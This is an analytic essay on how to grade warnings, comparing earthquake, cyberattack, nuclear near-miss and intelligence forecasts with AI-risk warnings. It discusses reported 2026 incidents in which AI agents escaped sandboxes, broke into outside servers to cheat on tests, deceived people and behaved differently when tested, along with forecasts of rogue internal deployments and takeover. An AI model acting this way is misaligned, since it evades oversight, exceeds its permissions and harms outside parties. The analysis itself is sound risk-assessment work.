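Asking people to try harder, paying them for unbiased answers and warning them about hindsight bias all failed in the experiments Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed. In their own study, a judge told some mock jurors to imagine how things could have turned out differently. Of those jurors, 56% held the city responsible, compared with 58% of jurors who received no such instruction.

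Making people write down alternative outcomes seems to work better. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which doctors learned a patient's diagnosis and then judged how likely it had looked beforehand. Doctors who first had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, though still some. Two or three alternatives are best, because people who struggle to think of more may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

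Guilbault and colleagues, however, found as much hindsight bias in studies that tried to reduce it as in other studies. That average may combine one useful remedy with several useless ones. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* raises the possibility that considering alternatives only pulls people's answers towards the middle, which would also make a truly predictable event look less predictable than it was.

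Expertise does not reliably protect people either. Roese and Vohs think it helps mainly in fields such as weather forecasting, where experts get frequent, clear feedback. People who forecast AI incidents get very little such feedback.

The exercise is still useful for testing a list of missed signals. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists several from the nine months before the July attack and says that the most surprising thing about the attack was people's surprise. The signals include GTG-1002, the AI-assisted theft of hundreds of millions of records from Mexican government agencies, and a ransomware attack apparently run by an AI agent from start to finish. Anthropic also reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview got out of its sandbox and posted on public web pages.

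If the big story of July had instead been criminals using an AI model to cut off a city's water, the same list would look just as convincing. Its example of Claude helping hackers look for a way into a Mexican water company's controls would look like the obvious warning. The list is good evidence that serious hacking by AI was coming, but only the Mythos Preview episode points towards a laboratory's own tests.

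A second error is outcome bias, or judging a decision by its result, which can occur even when everyone agrees about the probability. Baron and Hershey (1988) described a doctor who goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision more highly when the patient lived than when the patient died, although the risk was the same. In court, this bias can work against anyone who has caused an accident because, according to *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, it leads people to assume that the person was careless.

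Outcome bias also affects forecasters' reputations. A person who gave an event a 10% chance may have judged the odds well even if it happened, and a warning based on a poor argument can come true by luck.

### A grading procedure

These findings suggest the following way to grade a warning:

1. Find the text the person published before the event, and its date. Ignore later summaries and recollections.
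2. List every prediction the author made on the subject, including those that failed and those that had no deadline.
3. Give separate marks for the class of event, the mechanism, the date and the severity. If the author gave no date, the mark is "none given" and doesn't count as a success.
4. Work out what a simple trend or base rate would have predicted.
5. Where possible, use graders who do not know what happened.
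6. Count the false alarms, meaning similar warnings that no such event followed.

An invented example shows why the second and fourth steps matter. A person makes ten dated predictions, giving each a 70% chance, and four come true. A simple base rate would have given each one 30%. On the four successes alone, the person's Brier score is 0.09 and the base rate's is 0.49, so the person looks brilliant. On all ten, the scores are 0.33 and 0.25. Forecasters often express such a comparison as

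skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score),

which is −0.32 here. A negative figure means that the simple rule did better.

The fifth step is the hardest, because nearly everyone who knows enough to grade a warning about AI has heard of the July attack. Fischhoff's false endings suggest a way around this. People who have not followed the news could read a warning from before 2026 and four descriptions of incidents, one real and three invented but equally plausible, then choose the incident that the warning best predicts. If they choose the real one about a quarter of the time, the warning was too vague to distinguish it from the others. A language model trained only on text from before July 2026 could make the choice instead.

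### The audit of early AI-safety texts

After the July attack, Luke Muehlhauser had Anthropic's Claude models assess how well several early warnings about AI had held up. These included a 2006 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro; and *Superintelligence*, a book the philosopher Nick Bostrom drafted in 2013.

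Summarizing the results, Muehlhauser says that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were mostly right about the broad outline of the problem but mostly wrong about what the technology would look like. He says that some of the drives Omohundro described have now appeared in AI systems quite unlike the ones Omohundro expected.

That verdict is plausible. Omohundro argued that a capable system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goals, unless its designers prevented this. An agent that attacks a server because it lacks a file for a spreadsheet fits this general idea well. But these writers were mostly thinking of systems that would pursue explicit goals and might redesign themselves, and Bostrom also wrote at length about copying human brains into software. None of them expected the first such systems to be language models trained on human writing.

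There are misses within the hits as well. Omohundro thought advanced systems would try to avoid counterfeit success, which means satisfying the measure of a goal without achieving the goal. The July agents worked hard to produce exactly that. (In fairness, he also described an early program that had learned to claim credit it had not earned.)

The audit follows parts of the procedure. It used dated texts, and Muehlhauser asked Claude for each text's clearest errors as well as its successes. But the graders knew what had happened by 2026, and he did not check their assessments himself. He also picked documents he considered significant, and a text may seem significant partly because it turned out to be right. An audit of every AI forecast from those years would probably find more failures.

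Neither Muehlhauser nor his graders were neutral. He had led Yudkowsky's institute from 2011 to 2015. A fourth document was a 2013 conversation between him, Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, who now runs the company that makes Claude. Language models may also be too generous. In *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, a user who had Claude assess people's past statements warned that it seems to lean towards saying nice things about them. But Claude did criticize Yudkowsky, concluding that he was both the most wrong and the most prescient person in the 2013 conversation.

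The biggest gap is the lack of a baseline. A comment on *The AI people have been right a lot* points out that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had made dangerous AI familiar by 1999. If a screenwriter could have earned the same mark for predicting the general type of event, the mark isn't evidence of special insight.

This is a strong objection to giving anyone credit for predicting that "AI will turn on us", but a weaker objection to giving credit for predicting the mechanism. The machines in *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* are at war with people. The early texts described a system that has no hostility toward people but does damage because they or their safeguards block it from reaching an ordinary goal. The attempted break-in over the spreadsheet task is much closer to that description than to either film.

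### How AI 2027 graded itself

Few warnings contain enough numbers for anyone to measure how far off they were. AI 2027 does, and the group behind it, the AI Futures Project, has graded it. The group first estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later said the figure was "more like 75%".

At 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace, a year of real progress covers about eight to nine months of the scenario. The scenario was published in April 2025 and has AI systems matching the best human programmers 23 months later, in March 2027. Dividing 23 by 0.65 moves that date to about March 2028, and dividing by 0.75 moves it to about November 2027.

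The forecasters graded their own predictions, but outsiders can check the numbers. For example, they expected AI agents to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The best published scores at the end of August 2025 were about 75%.

Whether 65% of the predicted pace is a good result for AI 2027 depends on which forecast it is compared with. A forecaster who had expected half the scenario's pace would have been closer, missing by 15 percentage points rather than 35. If the actual pace was 75%, both would have missed by 25 points. The LEAP panel's median expert seems to have expected too little progress, so AI 2027 could be too fast and still be a better guide than the experts.

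The grade measures how fast the technology advances and is weak evidence about incidents, because a scenario can be right about how capable AI systems become and wrong about whether they attack anyone.

### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. More people were due to vote that year than in any previous year, and the Forum warned that false content, much of it made with AI, could seriously disrupt elections. Many officials and journalists gave similar warnings.

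The predicted deepfakes did appear. That same month, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a computer-generated imitation of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the state's primary. But researchers who looked for a wave of such cases found surprisingly few. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral examples of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election and 11 during the European and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they had changed a result.

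Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world. In half of them, nobody intended to deceive. In most of the deceptive cases, the content would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the main elections.

Each of these studies has gaps. Researchers can count only the fakes they find, they can't see most private messages, and Meta has an interest in a reassuring answer. None of the studies measured votes directly, so a small effect in a close race remains possible, though a large effect on many elections would have been much harder to miss.

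A simple base rate would have predicted the outcome better than the warnings did. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and concluded that campaign contact has, on average, about zero effect on whom people vote for in general elections. A forecaster who started from that finding would have expected many deepfakes but very little change in election results.

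The election warnings and the early AI-safety texts have almost opposite strengths:

| Warning | Class | Mechanism | Date | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI-safety texts | Right | Right about motives, wrong about the technology | None given | Not yet tested |
| AI 2027 | Right so far | Too early to say | Too soon | Not yet tested |
| Deepfakes in the 2024 elections | Right | Partly right | Right | Much too high |

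A single verdict of "right" or "wrong" would hide these differences. People who warned about 2024 also deserve some credit for naming a year, because it lets us tell that they overestimated the harm.

### What one success says about the next prediction

After the July attack, the writer Tomas Pueyo argued in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* (2026) that an AI escaping its sandbox is exactly what the pessimists predicted, so their other predictions are now more likely. Those include AI systems that copy themselves across the internet and try to stop humans from interfering. Many others seem to share this conclusion.

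The direction is right, but the size of the change depends on how precise the successful prediction was. Suppose you think it equally likely that a warner is reliable or unreliable. If a prediction has probability a of coming true when the warner is reliable and b when the warner is not, then after a success

P(reliable) = a / (a + b).

A vague prediction might come true 90% of the time for a reliable warner and 60% of the time for an unreliable one. A precise prediction might come true 20% of the time for the first and 2% for the second. The table also shows what a failure does:

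| Evidence | If reliable | If unreliable | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague prediction comes true | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Vague prediction fails | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Precise prediction comes true | 20% | 2% | 91% |
| Precise prediction fails | 80% | 98% | 45% |

A failed precise prediction lowers trust only a little, so a person can make many bold predictions and wait for one to succeed. Graders therefore have to count the false alarms. If the predictions are independent, one precise success and nine precise failures leave trust at 62%, about the same as one vague success.

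Our trust in the warner must then affect how we judge their next prediction. Suppose that prediction has a 50% chance of being true if the warner is reliable and 10% if not. If we start out thinking the warner is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, the prediction has a 30% chance of being true. A vague earlier warning that came true raises that only to 34%, while a precise one raises it to 46%.

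The July attack is an intermediate case for the early warners. They gave no date, but they described the motive better than the films had. If their prediction had a 60% chance of coming true for a reliable warner and 20% for an unreliable one, trust in them rises to 75% and confidence in their next prediction to 40%, which is a real increase but far from proof.

The next prediction must also follow from the same theory without many extra assumptions. An AI system breaking into a company to cheat on a test supports the idea that AI systems will cross boundaries to reach a goal. Predicting that a system will take over the world also requires assuming it can get a great deal of computing power and electricity, and Pueyo lists the limited supply of both as a reason for optimism.

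Pueyo also mentions two apparent misses. He had feared that an AI would improve itself to superhuman level within hours, which some of the early texts suggested could happen, but so far progress has taken months or years. That warning had no deadline, so it could still come true. He also says that everybody expected the first such attack to come from openly available models, but it came from a leading laboratory. Pueyo thought his estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone had probably fallen, mainly because people had begun to react.

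Some commentators were reassured that the attack did little damage. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that a cancer patient's first symptom may be only a mild cough. If, to use invented numbers, pessimists gave a 10% chance that the first attack of this kind would do serious damage and optimists gave 1%, a mild attack was 90% likely on the pessimists' view and 99% likely on the optimists'. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.91, so a mild attack barely favours the optimists. Twenty mild attacks in a row would favour them by almost seven to one, provided that the later systems were no more dangerous than the earlier ones. Alexander expects them to be more dangerous, so even that record would probably not reassure him.

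### When a warning prevents the event

People whose predictions fail sometimes say that their warning prevented the harm. This can be true, and a grader who ignores that possibility would mark down the most useful warnings.

Suppose that precautions stop four out of five events that would otherwise have happened. The vague prediction in the table then has an 18% chance of coming true if the warner is reliable and 12% if not. If nothing happens, trust in the warner falls only from 50% to 48%, whereas without precautions it would have fallen to 20%. The more effective the precautions were, the more they excuse a warning that didn't come true, and precautions that had no effect don't excuse it at all.

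If a predicted incident did not happen, a grader can look for evidence that the warning prevented it. The first check is whether anyone took a precaution because of the warning and before the danger was due. If the precaution worked, places that did not take it should have suffered more, and there should be traces of failed attempts, such as blocked requests or attackers caught early.

The warnings about the 2024 elections led to action. In February, the US telecommunications regulator ruled that automated calls using AI-generated voices were illegal without the recipient's consent. By November, about 20 American states had laws on deepfakes in elections. OpenAI said that in the month before the presidential election, ChatGPT refused over 250,000 requests for images of the candidates.

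But there was no obvious wave of damage in the states without such laws. Many of the refused requests were probably jokes, and anyone determined to deceive could have used an image generator without such a filter. The precautions may have stopped some fakes, but they don't explain why the ones that got through seem to have had so little effect.

Warners can make this easier to judge by giving two forecasts in advance. In October 2026, for example, a warner might put the chance of another laboratory's agents attacking an outside company by the end of 2027 at 60% if test environments stay as they are, and at 15% if every laboratory cuts its agents off from shared servers. If the laboratories do cut them off and no attack happens, a grader can use their logs to help work out why. Hundreds of blocked attempts would support the warning. If the agents had stopped trying, the grader would give the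 precaution less credit and would have to ask whether better training had removed the danger or the warner had overestimated it.

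## How long-standing warnings fared in other fields

Most warnings about AI are too recent to have much of a record. Earthquake scientists, defence officials, nuclear engineers and intelligence analysts have been giving warnings for decades, so it is easier to see which parts came true.

### The Parkfield earthquake

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas fault in central California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, predicted that the next would come around the start of 1988, and with 95% confidence before 1993. *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993) notes that this was the first earthquake prediction the official US review council had approved.

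*Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) reports that the earthquake came on 28 September 2004, had a magnitude of 6.0 and broke the expected section of the fault. Bakun and Lindh were right about the type of event, the place and the size, but the earthquake came after the deadline. A 95% forecast that misses its deadline earns a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible.

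Much of the false confidence came from the way they treated one earthquake. They assumed that stress on the fault builds up at a steady rate and that the fault breaks when the stress reaches a fixed limit. A smaller shock could set off an earthquake early, but none could come late. On this theory the 1934 earthquake was an early one, so they left it out and fitted a line through the other five:

year = 1836.2 + 21.71 × n,

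where n is the earthquake's place in the series. The seventh falls in 1988. The five remaining dates lie very close to the line, which is why the margin of error was only 5.2 years either way.

The actual gaps between the six earthquakes were about 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. A standard calculation using all five gaps also centres on 1988, but its 95% range is about 1966 to 2010. That range includes 2004 but is too wide to help anyone plan.

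Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, objected that Bakun and Lindh had omitted the 1934 earthquake because it did not fit. An official review, USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond* (1994), concluded that the prediction should have allowed for the chance that the theory itself was wrong. A forecaster in mid-1985 who gave the theory a 50% chance of being right, and otherwise assumed a steady hazard of 10% a year, would have put the chance of an earthquake before 1993 at 74% instead of 95%.

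The review's own estimate was about 10% a year. At a constant rate from the start of 1993, that meant a 69% chance of an earthquake by September 2004. This less precise forecast did much better than the original.

Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, reject the idea that the prediction was right but late. They argue that an earthquake fitting the general description was reasonably likely to happen by chance, and that the 2004 earthquake differed in character from the predicted one. For example, it broke the fault from southeast to northwest, whereas those of 1934 and 1966 had run the other way. These are good reasons not to count the 2004 earthquake as a success for the theory. But filling Parkfield with instruments was still useful, because they recorded the earthquake in more detail than any earlier one.

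Those instruments picked up no clear warning signs. A magnitude 5 shock had come 17 minutes before each of the previous two main shocks, in 1934 and 1966, but nothing similar happened before the one in 2004.

AI break-ins are much harder to forecast than earthquakes at Parkfield. Bakun and Lindh could draw on six earthquakes over more than a century, on a fault that plate movement loads at a nearly constant rate. The first known break-ins by AI laboratories' agents happened only in 2026, and companies replace their models and defences within months. A confident date for the next AI incident therefore deserves more suspicion than the Parkfield date did, especially if it depends on leaving out a case that doesn't fit.

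### The cyber Pearl Harbor

In 1991, the security writer Winn Schwartau told a US congressional committee that poorly protected computers were an "electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". Officials repeated the warning for decades. In the best-known version, in October 2012, US defence secretary Leon Panetta said attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. He said the result could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life.

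Serious attacks did follow, and one had already happened:

| Attack | Victim | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz | Damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges |
| December 2015 | Ukrainian electricity companies | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
| December 2016 | Kyiv's power supply | Part of the city lost power for about an hour |
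| NotPetya, June 2017 | Ukrainian organizations, then companies worldwide | About $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate |

The warnings were right that code could break machines and cut off power, but wrong about how severe the attacks would be and mostly wrong about who the victim would be. Stuxnet did physical damage, but the United States is widely believed to have helped make it. NotPetya, the most expensive attack, spread through Ukrainian accounting software and made ordinary office computers unusable, but it didn't seize control of any railway or dam.

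Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, argued in a 2013 article, *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, that these scenarios assume society will fall apart when its infrastructure fails, whereas the history of blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing shows that people usually cope. In 2019, he and Michael Middleton traced the Pearl Harbor comparison from 1991 to 2016 and found that its meaning had hardly changed. They connected it with a common criticism after Russia interfered in the 2016 election, which was that the United States had been watching for the wrong kind of threat. Russia had stolen and published emails, which did not require attacking infrastructure such as power stations. A warning that is right about the broad class of incident can still do harm if it leads defenders to protect the wrong targets.

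Those who gave the warning can reasonably reply that it had no deadline, so it could still come true, and that the ability to do great damage may well exist. In February 2024, US agencies said that hackers working for the Chinese state had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. But 35 years without the event are evidence against a high hazard. So long a gap would have a probability of about 3% if the hazard were 10% a year and 50% if it were 2%, which favours the lower rate by about 16 to one.

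One reason governments able to black out American cities haven't done so is that the United States might retaliate. That reason probably doesn't apply to the July breach, because OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test and no threat of retaliation was holding them back. The record of cyber Pearl Harbor warnings is therefore a better guide to AI attacks ordered by states than to attacks nobody ordered.

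### Near misses at nuclear plants

Accidents that damage a reactor's core are too rare for anyone to estimate their rate by counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore also studies near misses, and since 1979 it has run a programme that calculates how close each one came to disaster. Its method works roughly like this:

1. Establish what failed during the event and what still worked.
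2. Treat the equipment that failed as certain to fail, and give the equipment that worked its usual probability of failing.
3. List the combinations of further failures that would have damaged the core, calculate the probability of each, and add them up.

The result is the conditional core damage probability. The second step matters most because it treats the good outcome as partly luck. An event is a "precursor" if the probability is at least one in a million, and a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

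On 10 August 2020, a violent windstorm cut the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa off from the electricity grid for about a day. The reactor shut down but still needed cooling, which depended on two diesel generators. Both ran, but storm debris clogged a filter in the water supply that cooled the equipment, and staff had to bypass the filter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of core damage at about 8 in 10,000.

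The real calculation covers many sequences, but a simplified version with invented figures shows the logic. Suppose each generator has a 3% chance of failing during the blackout. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.09% of the time. But debris in the water could stop both at once, and if that has a 0.3% chance, the total is about 0.4%. Suppose also that, if both fail, there is a 20% chance that the crew cannot restore power or cool the core some other way in time. The probability of core damage is then

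0.4% × 20% = 0.08%,

or 8 in 10,000. If the analyst had overlooked the debris, the answer would have been less than a quarter of that.

The best argument for studying near misses is an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which happened before the programme existed. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they found the problem after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core, but the warning did not reach operators at other plants. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted. The NRC's analysts later estimated the conditional probability of core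 damage in the 1977 event at about 7%.

The accuracy of the probabilities is harder to judge. The programme's first large study, published in 1982, used events from 1969 to 1979 to estimate between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core accidents in every 1,000 years of reactor operation. The industry's safety institute argued that this was about thirty times too high. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without such an accident, whereas the study's rate would predict at least seven.

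The clean record does not prove the institute right, because plants changed a lot after Three Mile Island, partly in response to such studies. It also cannot confirm the much lower rates that plant operators now claim. By the rule of three, 4,000 reactor-years without an accident show only that the rate is probably below about one in 1,300 per reactor-year. The method is therefore easier to defend as a way to decide which near misses deserve attention than as a forecast of the number of accidents.

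Using near misses to judge a warning also depends on somebody noticing them. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later put the probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000, but the hole had grown for years before anyone included it in a risk estimate.

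Companies may soon have to think about AI incidents in a similar way. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, voluntary guidance from three US agencies in October 2026 defines a "near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. In one example from AISI's July tests, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and a volunteer rejected it. To calculate how close that came to causing harm, an analyst would need to know how often volunteers accept such code and how often the accepted code does damage. If, to use invented numbers, volunteers accepted it one time in 20 and it then did damage half the time, the conditional probability of harm would be 2.5%. Nobody seems to have measured the real rates.

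The Nuclear Regulatory Commission knows how often diesel generators fail because nuclear plants have tested them for decades. No comparable figures exist for sandboxes, and any that a company collected would go out of date when it changed its model. Unlike a stuck valve, an agent that meets one barrier may also spend hours trying to get around it and then tell other agents how. Multiplying the failure rates of several barriers could therefore make an AI company look far safer than it is.

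### Signals and noise

American intelligence officers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941 and knew that war was close. On 27 November, the Navy sent the Pacific Fleet a "war warning" saying it expected an aggressive move by Japan within days. The message listed the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as likely targets. Ten days later, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Unlike the Parkfield prediction, which was wrong only about the time, this warning was right about the type of event and the time but wrong about the place.

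In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained why the signs of the attack had not stood out beforehand. One intercepted message asked Japan's consulate in Honolulu to report exactly where ships lay in the harbour. It looked like an obvious clue after the attack, but Japan had also asked about ships in other ports. Wohlstetter called such clues signals and the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them noise. She argued that telling them apart is far easier once you know what happened, and the later experiments on hindsight bias support this.

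*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, compares the AI incidents of 2026 with the warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the head of the CIA thought the system was "blinking red". The comparison is a fair reason to take the incidents seriously. But the official inquiry found that most of the threat reports in the summer of 2001 had pointed to targets overseas, so they too were a better guide to when an attack would come than to where.

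The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. In his view, the worst ones usually come from leaders who misjudge or ignore a warning, and less often from a lack of information. He also thought that every remedy has a cost. If analysts lower the threshold for sounding an alarm, they will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and leaders will start to ignore them. Israel mobilized some of its forces in May 1973 for a war that did not come. In October, its leaders discounted similar signs until hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. (The May mobilization may also have helped put Egypt off, in which case it was not really a false alarm.)

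During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies tried to make warning more systematic with a method called indications and warning. Analysts list in advance what an enemy would have to do before attacking, such as moving troops or stockpiling equipment, and then watch for those steps. Each step on the list is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication. Writing the list first gives some protection against hindsight, because nobody can later add whichever sign turned out to matter.

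### The method applied to AI

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted this method for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. By "loss of control" they mean that an AI system departs from its limits so far that people can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. They list seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate;
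- manipulation of people or of other AI systems;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown;
- unauthorized resource acquisition, such as gaining access to a restricted network;
- goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but goes wrong elsewhere;
- drift, in which a system's good behaviour gradually wears away.

The evidence then determines a warning level. The report's text refers to five levels, but its chart has six, numbered 0 to 5. The authors most likely do not count Level 0, which means nothing is wrong, as a warning.

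| Level | Main conditions, in brief |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern of incidents in real use, two or more indicators together, or indications becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that undermine safety mechanisms |
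| 5 | Controls and corrections fail, with harm on a large scale |

None of these levels comes with a probability or a date. The report says even a 5% probability of the worst case should lead leaders to act, but it doesn't estimate that probability. The levels describe what has already happened, so a reader who learns that the world is at Level 2 still doesn't know how likely Level 4 is within a year.

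The alert system at Parkfield attached a probability and a time window to its warnings. At its highest level, scientists put the chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours at 37%. According to the USGS review, the system reached that level in October 1992 and again in November 1993, and the earthquake did not follow either time. If both alerts carried a 37% chance, two misses in a row had a probability of 40%, so they are little evidence against the figure. Ten misses in a row would have been strong evidence that it was too high. "Level 2" has no stated probability, so no number of quiet months could show that it was wrong in the same way.

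In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, applied its framework to the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's break-ins and AISI's July tests, and placed them at Level 2. It reasoned that the incidents had reached real systems and all pointed to the same indicator, unauthorized resource acquisition.

Another reader could defend a different level from the same chart. The agents were taking tests, which might suggest Level 1, but the damage to outside systems makes that hard to accept. The think tank itself found unauthorized resource acquisition, deception and manipulation together in AISI's worst case. Two such indicators meet one of the conditions for Level 3, and three in a single case meet one of those for Level 4, though it is unclear from the chart whether meeting one of those conditions is enough.

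In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma said that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. The companies did stop their agents, so this criterion is a good reason to keep the summer's incidents below Level 4, but it is no reason to prefer Level 2 to Level 3.

The starting point is also a problem. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues described a coding assistant that had deleted a company's live database in 2025 and created over 4,000 fake user records. They saw three indicators in that one case. They took no position on the current level, but by their chart the world was already at Level 2 or higher. If so, the most serious break-ins so far by laboratories' agents did not change the level. Policymakers can use a scale this coarse to see that something deserves attention, but not to see whether the danger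 is growing.

Nobody seems to have validated the framework. It came from four closed-door expert discussions, follow-up interviews and two simulated crises. Those are sensible ways to draw up a list, but they don't show that serious incidents become more likely as the level rises. A first check would be to give several people the same incident reports and see whether they choose the same level. A harder one would be to work out the level for each month since 2023, using only what the public knew at the time, and see whether serious incidents were more common after higher levels.

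Even a validated scale would have to account for how fast AI incidents can develop. Cold War analysts watched for troop movements that took days or weeks. After OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, its agents were back on the internet within hours. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that at the highest levels there may be too little time to contain a problem after detecting it.

An enemy who knows which signs analysts watch for can hide them. AI systems may also hide warning signs, without any plan to deceive, if they behave better whenever they recognize a test. But AI companies have an advantage over most intelligence agencies, because they can record everything their AI agents do and often read the agents' written reasoning. These records help only if someone reads them in time, and OpenAI read many of its own only after the July attack.

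## Warnings that are still open

By early December 2026, several well-known warnings about AI had neither come true nor failed. They concern a swarm of agents that takes over the internet, agents that hide inside an AI company, an AI program that spreads by itself, and an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion.

### A swarm that takes over the internet

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei described the agents that had attacked Hugging Face and wrote that in six to twelve months "such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet". He wrote that it would use a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one controller, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The six-to-twelve-month period runs from mid-March to mid-September 2027.

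He was predicting an ability, and he called even that a worry, so the claim could be right even if no swarm ever tries. The swarm he imagined had more skill than the July agents but a similar tendency to ignore limits. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) opens by reporting that such a swarm could potentially seize control of computers across the internet within half a year. That sounds more like a forecast of an event than of an ability, and it keeps only the early end of his range.

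The September warning is still more precise than Amodei's June warning that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". He had also made a dated prediction in early 2025, when he said that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Fortune (2026) judged this largely true at Anthropic itself, and considered him more reliable about when abilities arrive than about their effects on the world. That is a reason to take the date he gives for the ability more seriously than his figure for the damage.

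A forecaster could ask about the completed event, "By 12 September 2027, will a national cybersecurity agency confirm that AI agents controlled at least ten million devices at once, for at least a week, without any person having ordered it?" Amodei's claim needs a different test. Evaluators could release agents on one machine in a large simulated internet with live defenders, and count the networks the agents still control a week later. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access. That access may allow them to run such a test.

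Many security experts doubt the forecast. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify says in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) that taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. The history of computer worms supports her. In 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another, took ten minutes to reach about 90% of the machines with the flaw it exploited, but only about 75,000 machines had that flaw. An AI swarm might get further by finding a new flaw whenever the old one stopped working, so its reach would depend much more on how often it could do that than on how fast it spread.

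A swarm could also do great damage without controlling most of the internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. In 2024, one faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*.

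Computing power is another obstacle. An ordinary botnet costs little to run, but a swarm of agents needs an AI model and computers to run it on. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called this a leash. A company that supplies the model can cut the swarm off, and attackers who use an open model must pay for the computers. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Gulf News that very few places could host today's most capable models. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, replied in effect that an agent could rent computers from a cloud company and so escape its developer's control.

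Lee and Thickstun's argument is strong against a swarm in which every hijacked machine runs its own model, but weaker against a few hundred agents that direct ordinary malware on millions of machines. Nothing close to that has happened. In July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that focuses on AI risk. If that means about fifty servers, ten million devices would be about 200,000 times as many.

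### Hidden agents inside an AI company

On 28 August 2026, Cotra wrote that frontier agents "will likely be capable of establishing such a rogue deployment in six months". By "rogue deployment" she meant agents that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. The six months end on 28 February 2027.

She was also forecasting an ability, though her "likely" is a stronger claim than Amodei's "could". She was less definite about whether agents would try, and called it plausible that a hidden deployment could eventually lead to a takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the company and later of governments. Some readers seem to have thought she was predicting that the takeover would happen within six months.

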